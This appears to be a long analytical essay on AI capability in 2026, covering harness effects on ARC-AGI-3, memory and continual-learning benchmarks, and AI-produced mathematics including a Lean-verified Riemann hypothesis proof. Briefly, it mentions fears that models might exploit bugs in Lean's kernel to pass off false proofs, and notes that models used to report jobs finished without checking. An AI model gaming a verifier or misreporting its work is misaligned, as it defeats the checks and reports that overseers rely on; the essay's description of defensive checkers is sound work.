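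The difference in performance could come from ordinary programming, or the programming could have only removed an obstacle for the model. To decide which explanation is right, we need to know what the added parts do and what happens when someone changes one part but keeps the model the same.

### What each part does

Trained chain of thought is built into a model's weights, so it can't be removed the way a tool can. But developers can set how much a model reasons before it acts. With the less successful of the two harnesses, Astra scored 17.5 per cent at low reasoning effort and 62.7 per cent at maximum effort.

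Tools such as a command line let the model calculate exactly and test its own work. Retrieval supplies facts. The software cuts documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When a question arrives, the software finds the passages whose lists are closest to the question's and pastes those passages into the context window. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* that this helps because the knowledge in a model's weights is quick to use but incomplete, frozen after training and hard to correct.

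Many harnesses also give the model a workspace, with files and logs that persist between sessions. The workspace may contain "skills", written procedures with steps, checks and advice on recovering from errors. Zhang et al. argue that workspaces and skills together turn a chatbot into something like a colleague. Like a page of an office handbook, a skill contains human knowledge.

Another addition is to make several attempts and have a checker choose between them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

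1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, at least one of eight attempts will succeed 94 per cent of the time. But the system has to recognise the successful attempt. If a checker passes every right answer and one wrong answer in ten, and the system delivers the first answer that passes, it will be right 79 per cent of the time. If it chooses at random, it will be right 30 per cent of the time, however many attempts it makes. Attempts by the same model also tend to share mistakes, which makes extra attempts less useful.

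With helper agents, one copy of the model splits up a task, hands the pieces to other copies that each start with an empty context window, and reads only their reports. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 helpers for eight days to write an operating system that starts up on a laptop. This shows that a team that large can finish a project, but how much the helpers added is unclear because Anthropic gave no result for a single copy doing the same job.

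### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Models receive each position as text, and they score higher if they solve the games in fewer moves. It is a good test of added parts because ARC Prize has run the same models on the same games with different software.

The harnesses differ mostly in how they handle memory. OpenAI investigated the difference in July, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest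 part.

OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier thinking in the context window, and compaction summarises a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result, but ARC Prize later found a larger effect with Astra.

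ARC Prize now reports two scores, one from each of two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the developer designed for its model, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
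|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Reasoning effort changes the score by 45 points on the Standard harness and by about 3 on the adapter. A model apparently needs much less reasoning each turn when it can keep its conclusions from earlier turns. Measuring the value of reasoning on only one of these harnesses would therefore give a misleading answer for the other.

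The row for no reasoning is the most informative. With no private reasoning to retain, the adapter still raises the model's score by more than 60 points. That suggests that much of the benefit comes from how the adapter keeps and summarises the conversation. Oddly, Astra does worse on the Standard harness with a little reasoning than with none. One guess is that a model that can't think privately puts more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness does keep.

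Other companies' models show the same pattern. A column in Infobae, by a writer who builds such systems for businesses, gives ARC Prize's November results for two of these models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79.3 per cent with the minimal harness and 97.7 per cent with the adapted one. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.9 and 99.1 per cent respectively.

The Standard score is fairer for comparing companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. The adapter score is more relevant to the claim about text-based tasks. The people who played the games could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, but a model can't do that if the harness deletes its reasoning. The adapter also contains no information about the games, and users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool Codex get the same two features. The adapter's drawback is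 that ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's service stores.

Even the cheaper runs were expensive. Astra's best result cost an average of about $340 for each of the 55 games in the test set, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried.

### One harness, better models

Changing the model while keeping the harness fixed has an even larger effect. In March 2026 the best score on the Standard harness was 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records a rise to 7.8 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol in early July and to 30.2 per cent with Claude Opus 5 later that month. Astra raised the best score to 62.7 per cent in September, and by November it had reached 81.2 per cent, according to Infobae. These gains came without new software, although the developers may have trained the models on similar games.

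News reports often mixed the two effects together. The most widespread comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent against Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the first figure comes from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake.

The harness's share of the improvement depends on whether the model or the harness changes first. Moving from Sol on the Standard harness to Astra on the adapter, both at maximum effort, raises the score by about 91 points. If the model changes first, the adapter adds the last 36 points, or 40 per cent of the gain. If the harness changes first, and Sol benefits as much as it did on the public games, the harness adds only 25 points, or a little over a quarter. The better model also made better use of its memory, so part of the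 gain required both changes.

### Software that contains part of the answer

A more elaborate harness can take over much more of the work. In July 2026 Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, presented Schema, a harness that makes a model proceed like a physicist:

1. The model turns each grid of coloured squares into objects and quantities that it can track.
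2. It writes a program that predicts how each move will change them.
3. It tests the program against the moves so far and corrects it.
4. It plans its next moves inside the program.

On the public games, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3 to 95.4 per cent without changing its weights. Including a result like this in the earlier calculation would attribute nearly all the improvement to the harness.

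ARC Prize has not verified the score, and the scoring method was generous. Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 on the first attempt, using more reasoning effort, and kept the better result. This amounts to two attempts with a perfect checker, since they used the benchmark's own score to choose between results. Someone who wants a contract drafted has no such score. Strands Agents says its general-purpose agent software raised Claude Opus 5's score to 99.95 per cent, but that is also the maker's own measurement.

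Software written for one task can be useless on another. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1 per cent on a game the harness's designers knew and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. The designers had solved the first game, and the model carried out their solution. Extra software can also add nothing. ARC Prize noted that one prize-winning entry in a contest for ARC-AGI-3 systems did best with all its extra software switched off.

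Unlike the Duke harness, Schema uses the same instructions for every game. A strong model also seems to need fewer instructions. When ARC Prize let Astra run code in another team's harness, Astra wrote its own programs to read the board, simulate the game and search for a plan. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs for finding a route, fighting and predicting patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. This is close to Schema's hand-written procedure. Chain of thought began as an instruction that users typed, and developers later trained it into the weights. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize expects the best ideas from harnesses to move into the models in the same way.

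### Marcus and the leaked code

According to Infobae, Marcus said in an interview published on 7 November 2026 that AI companies no longer rely on enlarging their models but let people believe they still do. He says that since late 2023 they have surrounded their models with conventional programs, which makes the products neurosymbolic, meaning that they combine neural networks with explicit rules. He thinks the companies keep quiet about this out of pride and because investors like a simple story.

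The leak of Claude Code's source in March 2026 seemed to support him. Anthropic had accidentally published more than 500,000 lines of code in about 1,900 files, all of it part of the harness. Researchers at MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi and University College London estimated that 98.4 per cent of the code was infrastructure around the simple loop that carries out the model's commands.

That percentage can't measure the model's contribution, because the code doesn't include the model, which consists of weights on Anthropic's servers. The other 1.6 per cent, some 8,000 lines, is the loop, which is part of the harness too. The length of a program is also a poor guide to its effect. A developer could delete thousands of lines that draw menus without making the system worse at programming, while OpenAI tripled Sol's score by changing two settings.

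Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, gave the usual reply in July, saying that with each new model his team deletes instructions and code the model no longer needs. He said the remaining code, apart from the visual interface, is mostly for security, permissions and automatic checks. If so, most of the code limits what the model may do and contains little knowledge of how to do it. Cherny has a stake in this account, but the rising scores on the Standard harness are consistent with it.

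The charge of secrecy is weak, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both published articles on how to design harnesses, and Amazon and Google DeepMind openly use the word "neurosymbolic". Marcus has a better point about reliability. In 2024 OpenAI wanted a model's answers to follow an exact format, like a form with fixed fields. In its test, training alone achieved this 93 per cent of the time, and adding a rule that prevented any other output raised the figure to 100 per cent. Similarly, a model told never to refund more than $500 may occasionally exceed that limit. Building the limit into the payment program prevents this, but the model still has to decide whether the customer deserves a refund.

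The columnist's experience lies between the two positions. Until 2025 he wrote rules for every case and used the model only to draft text or pick out a fact, because it lost track of the task within ten steps. Models used to report a job as finished without checking, forget the middle of long tasks and get stuck when a tool failed. He says all three faults are now less common, though none has disappeared, and he credits both better models and harnesses that check the work, store notes and assign subtasks.

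Marcus calls such additions patches and wants the field to start over. But the claim about text-based tasks allows for added parts, so his description of today's products isn't evidence against it.

### Whether the networks are still transformers

The network itself may also contain added parts, of which mixture of experts is the best documented. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single transformation that follows attention with many, called experts, and a small network picks a few of them for each token. If it picks 4 experts out of 100, the layer can store far more knowledge than it has to use for any one token. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a way to keep enlarging models once ordinary ones became too expensive, and name Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 among the open models that use it.

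Other changes reduce the computation that attention requires. In ordinary attention, each token draws on every earlier one, so a text of 100,000 tokens has about five billion pairs. Sparse attention limits each token to a selection of earlier ones. If each token draws on up to 2,000, there are at most 200 million pairs, 25 times fewer. Linear attention replaces the record of earlier tokens with a running summary of fixed size, so computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The summary may lose a detail such as an invoice number from page 3, so some designs mix linear layers with ordinary ones.

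These changes make a network more efficient to run but don't give it a new kind of ability. It still learns by predicting tokens, so it is still a language model in the sense of the claim. A network built entirely from linear attention would arguably no longer be a transformer. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues uses the word "language" more loosely, applying "LLM" to any large transformer-based model that handles text, code, images or tool commands.

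The companies behind the leading closed models don't publish full designs, so outsiders can't check how many experts these networks have, what kind of attention they use, or whether they run layers repeatedly. If OpenAI revealed, for example, that Astra depended on a new kind of memory inside the network, Astra's results would be evidence for the missing-parts view over the sufficiency view.

### Which systems fit the claim

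A better test of whether the additions are modest is whether someone has to rebuild them for each new task. The number of parts is a poor test, since one chess engine can account for all of the performance while a hundred small utilities add almost nothing. Astra with the Provider Adapter passes the rebuilding test, and so does Claude Code, despite its half a million lines, because the same program serves every user. Retrieval from a firm's documents also passes, since a new employee would get the same files. So do helper agents, which are copies of one model, though a thousand of them may cost more than the staff they replace.

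Neither the Duke harness nor the systems for which the columnist wrote a rule for every case fit, because a person had done part of the job in advance. Schema is a borderline case because its designers hadn't solved the games it works on, but they knew what kind of game to expect. An equivalent for office work might be a harness designed for tax returns, and its success would be evidence only about tax returns. If an accountant also had to add new checks to the harness for each client, a fair comparison with human work would have to include her hours.

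## Whether the models solve problems unlike those they were trained on

Accountants rarely see two identical cases, so a model that does their job has to solve problems that differ from those in its training data. Critics such as Marcus have long said that the models mostly recombine text from their training data, while supporters say that the models reason.

A model can solve a problem by repeating a stored answer, fitting new numbers into a solution it knows, combining known methods in a new way, or inventing a method. Most of a tax adviser's work falls in the middle of this range, and calling it recombination makes it no less useful to her clients. Whether models could reach human-level performance on text-based tasks depends on how much a problem can differ from familiar ones before their work gets worse.

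### Changing the details

One way to detect memorised answers is to change details that shouldn't make a problem harder. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, October 2024) turned 100 problems from a popular collection of school arithmetic into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, which suggests that they had been trained on the originals. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, scored about 95 per cent on both.

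Scores fell much more when the problems included irrelevant remarks. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The problem adds that five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Such remarks lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points and that of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, by 17.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

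The evidence didn't fully support that conclusion. The researchers didn't give the test to people, who make similar mistakes. Around 1980, French researchers told 97 young pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most of the pupils calculated an answer. Students learn from school exams to assume that each number in a question has a purpose. The reasoning model also lost only about half as many points as GPT-4o, so the weakness seemed to be a matter of degree.

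Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025) that reasoning models failed on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles, and that the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed. In a reply, Alex Lawsen pointed out that some of the test's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. He also argued that the longest answers exceeded the models' output limits, and that the models could instead write a short program to print the moves.

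Lawsen was right that some of the puzzles were impossible. The output limit explains less of the models' failure, because their accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi was already close to zero at ten disks, where the 1,023 moves fit comfortably within the limit. The models of 2025 could not reliably follow long procedures.

Newer models can work accurately on far longer tasks, at least when software checks their work. Anthropic reports that Claude translated a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, in 11 days and largely on its own. The result has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. This test isn't equivalent to Apple's puzzles, because Claude could correct any step that Lean rejected, while the puzzles gave the models no feedback. But professionals can usually check their work too. Because the proof already existed, the result is evidence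 that Claude can work accurately on a long task, more than evidence of originality.

### Puzzles that resist memorisation

Chollet designed his ARC-AGI puzzles so that memorised answers would not help. In the original edition, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to another grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the organisers keep the final test puzzles private. The rules rely only on ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry, so training on large amounts of text helps a model little.

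Later editions of ARC-AGI are harder to solve by trying many simple rules. ARC-AGI-2 combines several rules in one puzzle or makes a rule depend on the context. ARC-AGI-3 uses games, so the player also has to discover the goal and choose which actions to try.

| Edition | Human results | Early model score | Later model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Average of 64% on the public test puzzles | GPT-4o: 5% (2024) | Test version of o3: 87.5% (December 2024) |
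| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Average of 60%; at least two people solved each puzzle | o3: about 3% (2025) | Gemini 3 Deep Think: 84.6% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Untrained people can solve every game | Best model: 0.5% (March 2026) | Best model: 81.2% (November 2026) |

The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from ARC Prize's Standard harness. The o3 result was expensive because the model made about a thousand attempts at each puzzle.

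Models took five years to do well on the first edition of ARC-AGI, eleven months on the next and eight months on the latest. Supporters of the sufficiency view can reasonably cite this faster improvement, while critics can reply that the models still score very low at first on each new edition. If success on ARC-AGI-2 had shown a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules, the best model should have scored more than 0.5 per cent on games that untrained people could solve the same day.

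Keeping the puzzles private also doesn't stop developers from generating thousands of similar ones for practice, so the later scores may reflect what a model can do after its developer has prepared it for that type of puzzle. For an office task that no developer has prepared for, the first score of each edition may be a better guide than the last. Even the first score probably underestimates the model, because an unusual insurance claim is much closer to its training data than a game without instructions is.

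### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved mathematical problems guard better against memorised answers, because nobody has written a solution that the model could have learned. In December 2025 the mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved one without human help, using techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry than the one people usually used. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* noted that peer review was still pending. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, this was the first time a language model had settled a somewhat famous problem.

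The next result was on a much harder problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians had tried for decades to find out whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid, which the official prize problem allows. OpenAI also wrote the whole argument in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

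Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had described related results that he and Alpöge had obtained by building on a research programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started. So OpenAI's agents solved a famous problem that people had already brought within reach. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a stronger result, in which the flow breaks down with no outside force. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they hadn't released at the time, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. That leaves their result less secure than one with a complete Lean proof.

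On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* noted in November that confirming all the results could take some time.

One of the October results was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step toward the full Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*) that he had never expected to see it proved in his lifetime. He also said that the proof "uses a lot of things that people had toyed with" but hadn't put together. This supports the critics' description of the models as recombining what they have read, but it also makes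 that a much weaker criticism, since generations of specialists had failed to find the combination.

A model's failure rate can't be worked out from its successes alone. It can be measured on a fixed list of problems, such as the 68 open problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of them in the official run, or about 3 per cent. At that rate, a company would have to try roughly 24,000 problems of similar difficulty to collect 700 solutions. This isn't an estimate of how many problems OpenAI tried, because its manuscripts came from a different model and the problems probably vary in difficulty. But a model can solve hundreds of problems and still fail on nearly all the others it tries. Solving even 3 per cent of problems that mathematicians had left open is remarkable, but an employer using a model with that success rate would want to know which answers to trust.

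### The route to the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from a well-understood series of exceptions, every point where the function equals zero has real part ½. These points determine how far the actual number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. For the numbers up to a trillion, the estimate is about 37.6 billion primes and is wrong by about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error for numbers up to x (above 2,657) is always smaller than

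√x × ln(x) / 8π,

which is about 1.1 million for a trillion. Without the hypothesis, nobody can guarantee anything this tight for every larger number.

Claude had already tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis by August 2026. As Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, it made progress on a related problem instead. It proved that a larger share of the zeros lie where Riemann said they should than had been proved before. Anthropic describes this result as an unintended by-product of a request to attempt the hypothesis. Claude volunteered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

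That paper, published as Claude (2026), attributes the argument and its verification to Claude, and credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman studied the result, put it in context and took responsibility for communicating it.

The successful attempt took about six weeks. Alpöge's announcement includes a timeline that he says Claude compiled. thezvi reports that it begins on 6 October with OpenAI's "Stepanov determinant" and ends on 16 November with the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The attempt therefore started from a rival company's result.

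In 1969, Sergei Stepanov found a new way to prove a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. His method limits the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that is zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, which may be too weak a limit. But if each solution is a zero ten times over, there can be at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians check how many times a zero repeats, called its multiplicity, by taking derivatives. The method doesn't carry over directly to whole numbers, because one can't differentiate them.

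Alpöge says he saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to a corresponding setting for the real problem. There, he and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, which is about a million when X is a trillion. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, and he says Claude surprised him in this way tens of times and "far outpaced me near the finish line".

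We have only Alpöge's word for this division of credit. He works for the company that sells Claude, and he published his note the day after the company's shares began trading, though he called the timing "horrible" and denied any cynical motive. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he isn't yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, and his description of them came from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense". The evidence that the proof is correct is therefore stronger than the evidence for his account of who contributed what.

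Outsiders have still judged who deserves the credit. In a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the partnership to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". On 22 November Marcus posted, "Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!" Marcus thus gave Alpöge the main credit, whereas Alpöge himself gives Claude much of it.

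### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. He had also produced a version in ordinary mathematical writing, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he decided not to publish it. Both versions are too long for anyone to check by reading.

Lean's kernel, a small part of the program, checks that each step of a proof follows from logical axioms and earlier steps. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the steps, and no matter how many attempts failed before them. But the kernel doesn't check whether the theorem proved is the one people care about. For example, a careless or dishonest programmer could give the name "the Riemann hypothesis" to a trivial statement and prove that statement instead.

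The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (21 November 2026) describes how volunteers ruled this out. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined, written during the project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Volunteers put this statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's final theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people also compiled the code without errors. The Lean Focused Research Organisation, a non-profit that develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the conclusion that the proof is correct.

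The remaining worry was that the checking software might be faulty. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) explains that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel that year, and some people feared that a model might exploit a bug to pass off a false proof. Breitner had never seen a model do so unprompted, but he had just written a checker called con-leche to guard against it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that con-leche and another checker come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Both accepted Alpöge's proof, as did Lean's own kernel and several checkers written in other programming languages.

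Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). He also confirmed that the proof covers the generalised hypothesis for the Dirichlet L-functions, an important family of functions, but not every wider version. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

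After all this, an error is very unlikely. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, hasn't yet recognised the proof. This isn't a sign of doubt, because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

### A proof that nobody yet understands

Mathematicians want a proof to explain why a statement is true, and so far this one hasn't. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand.

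Conrad's complaint is somewhat fair as a criticism of Alpöge's professional conduct, since Alpöge left other people to explain the proof. But it is weak evidence against Claude's ability to solve the problem, because a proof that passes every check is correct even if the explanation comes later. Alpöge says he intends to write up the argument properly, and TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that researchers have begun to produce shorter versions.

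The lack of an explanation matters more in other kinds of work. A tax adviser who finds the right figure but can't explain it to the tax authority hasn't finished her job. A client also can't check 250,000 pages of advice, and no program can verify legal advice the way Lean's kernel verifies a proof. Claude clearly proved more than a typical mathematician could, but it hasn't yet explained its proof as well as a typical mathematician would.

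### What the proof refutes

The proof shows that language models can do more than retrieve or lightly adapt solutions from their training data. No accepted proof existed previously, and putting new numbers into an old argument wouldn't have produced one.

A leaked draft is unlikely to explain the result. Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician working alone in Rome, had shared a draft proof of more than 900 pages with colleagues months earlier, but Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, says that the two approaches are completely different. Masullo also avoided AI, partly because he feared that a model would use his ideas without credit. People using AI later found possible problems in his draft, so copying it might not have helped.

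It is harder to say whether Claude invented a new kind of mathematics. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao told Patel that a proof would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge's account fits a new connection, since he describes combining existing ideas and using theta lifts to do what derivatives do elsewhere. Keating's first impression was that the proof was completely different from familiar work. The Lean and Mathlib communities also expect it to contain new ideas, but these are all impressions until specialists can read the argument.

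Forecasters' surprise is some evidence that the step was large. Tao had speculated in October that the proof might come around 2050, and thezvi notes that forecasters on Metaculus still expected it in 2035 a week before the announcement. But experts also underestimate routine progress, so their surprise alone doesn't prove the ideas are original.

This uncertainty matters less for the claim about text-based tasks than for mathematics, because typical professionals rarely invent methods. A model that can adapt and combine known methods on the Riemann hypothesis isn't limited to familiar problems. A weaker form of the critics' argument could still be right, because success in mathematics may not carry over to other kinds of work. A model might combine methods very well in mathematics and still fail when an ordinary task changes slightly.

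### Who chose the problem and guided the work

Finding a worthwhile problem is part of research, and here people had already done it. Generations of mathematicians had established that the hypothesis was important, and Alpöge had wanted to solve it since he was a student. He also chose the approach. A less expert partner might have had Claude try one of the many approaches that had already failed, or might not have recognised which of Claude's ideas were promising.

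The other cases involved varying amounts of help. Schmitt says GPT-5 received none, but the problem was much less famous. Claude worked largely on its own on Fermat's Last Theorem, but it had a known proof to follow. In August Claude obtained a result nobody had asked for. This is a modest sign that it can find a worthwhile problem near the one it has been given, though Sumner was guiding the investigation.

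Outsiders also don't know what kind of system produced the Riemann proof. Alpöge's announcement didn't name the version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Without knowing the model, harness, number of attempts and cost, they can't tell how much came from a better model and how much from a very large search that used Lean to rule out errors.

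An experiment could separate Alpöge's contribution from Claude's. Anthropic could give the same system the results available on 6 October and have it attempt the proof again, both with a guide who knows no number theory and with no guide. The version used must not have been trained on the finished proof. If the system succeeded without Alpöge, that would show his guidance had only saved time. If it failed repeatedly, his choice of approach was probably essential.

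Researchers could test whether models can choose problems by giving a model and doctoral students the same field and budget but no research question. Specialists could then judge the proposed questions and the results without knowing who produced them.

A typical professional needs less independence than a research mathematician, because clients and managers usually supply the problem. But they don't supply the equivalent of Alpöge's six weeks of expert guidance. If a model needs a senior tax lawyer to guide it through an unusual case, it can help her but can't yet replace the colleague she would otherwise have given the case to.

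## Whether the models can learn on the job

A senior lawyer who guides a new colleague through an unusual case expects to give less help with the next one. Patel found that the models he tried to use as staff didn't need less help with later tasks. A system built on a language model can keep what it has learned in three places: the context window, notes stored outside the model, and the weights.

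Suppose a client rejects a letter because it "sounds like a bank". The model can adjust the next draft at once because the letter and the complaint are in its context window, but it loses both when the session ends. A saved note such as "client dislikes formal tone" lasts, and anyone can read or correct it. But the model has to write the right note, find it later and know how to apply it. If the correction changed the model's weights, the model could write in the right tone without looking anything up, but it might also start writing less formally to clients who prefer a formal tone.

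### Six months of work in tokens

An employee who reads and writes 50,000 tokens a day would go through 6 million tokens in 120 working days, or about six months. Several companies sell models with context windows of about a million tokens, enough for the first 20 days. The harness would have to shrink the six-month record to a twelfth of its length to fit it into half of such a window and leave the other half free for the current task.

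A larger window would help, but it would take far more computation. With ordinary attention, a model has to process about 18 trillion pairs of tokens for a text of 6 million tokens, 3,600 times as many as for a text of 100,000.

Compression loses information because the harness has to select what to keep before it is clear which details later tasks will need. For example, a supplier may mention in February that its factory closes every August. A summary would keep the agreed price and probably drop the closure, and in July the model would promise a customer an August delivery. Compression also hides patterns. If a client pays a few days late each month, no single delay is worth recording, so a model that reads only the summaries may never notice the pattern.

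A harness can instead save everything and retrieve what it needs, but then it has to find the right passage. *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) points out that old and new experiences compete for the limited space in the context window. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) studied an agent that kept all its knowledge in files. When a new level changed the task, every model tested filed its new knowledge separately without reconciling it with the old, and outdated notes could make the agent play worse. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) found that the same stored skill could improve or harm overall performance, depending only on which tasks the system retrieved it for.

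### What the benchmarks measure

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether systems improve with experience. Each of its six tasks is a series of problems that share a hidden pattern. In one, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

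A strong model could score well on such a series without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice, once with its experience and once with a fresh start on every problem, and calculate

gain = (R_with − R_without) / (R_max − R_without),

where R is the average score and R_max is the highest possible one. A system that averages 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25 per cent.

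| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Gain (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code, which compacts long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Automatic retrieval of stored memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Whole history in context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | $49.6 |
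| Notes the model writes itself | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| Notes the model writes itself | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 ± 3.0 | $13.3 |
| Notes the model writes itself | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | $14.3 |
| Whole history in context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | $15.2 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than specialised memory systems. That is a little too strong, since automatic retrieval worked just as well with GPT-5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with notes. Most of the series also have only a few dozen problems, so the result is little evidence of how a model would do in the fifth month of a job, when the whole history no longer fits in its context window.

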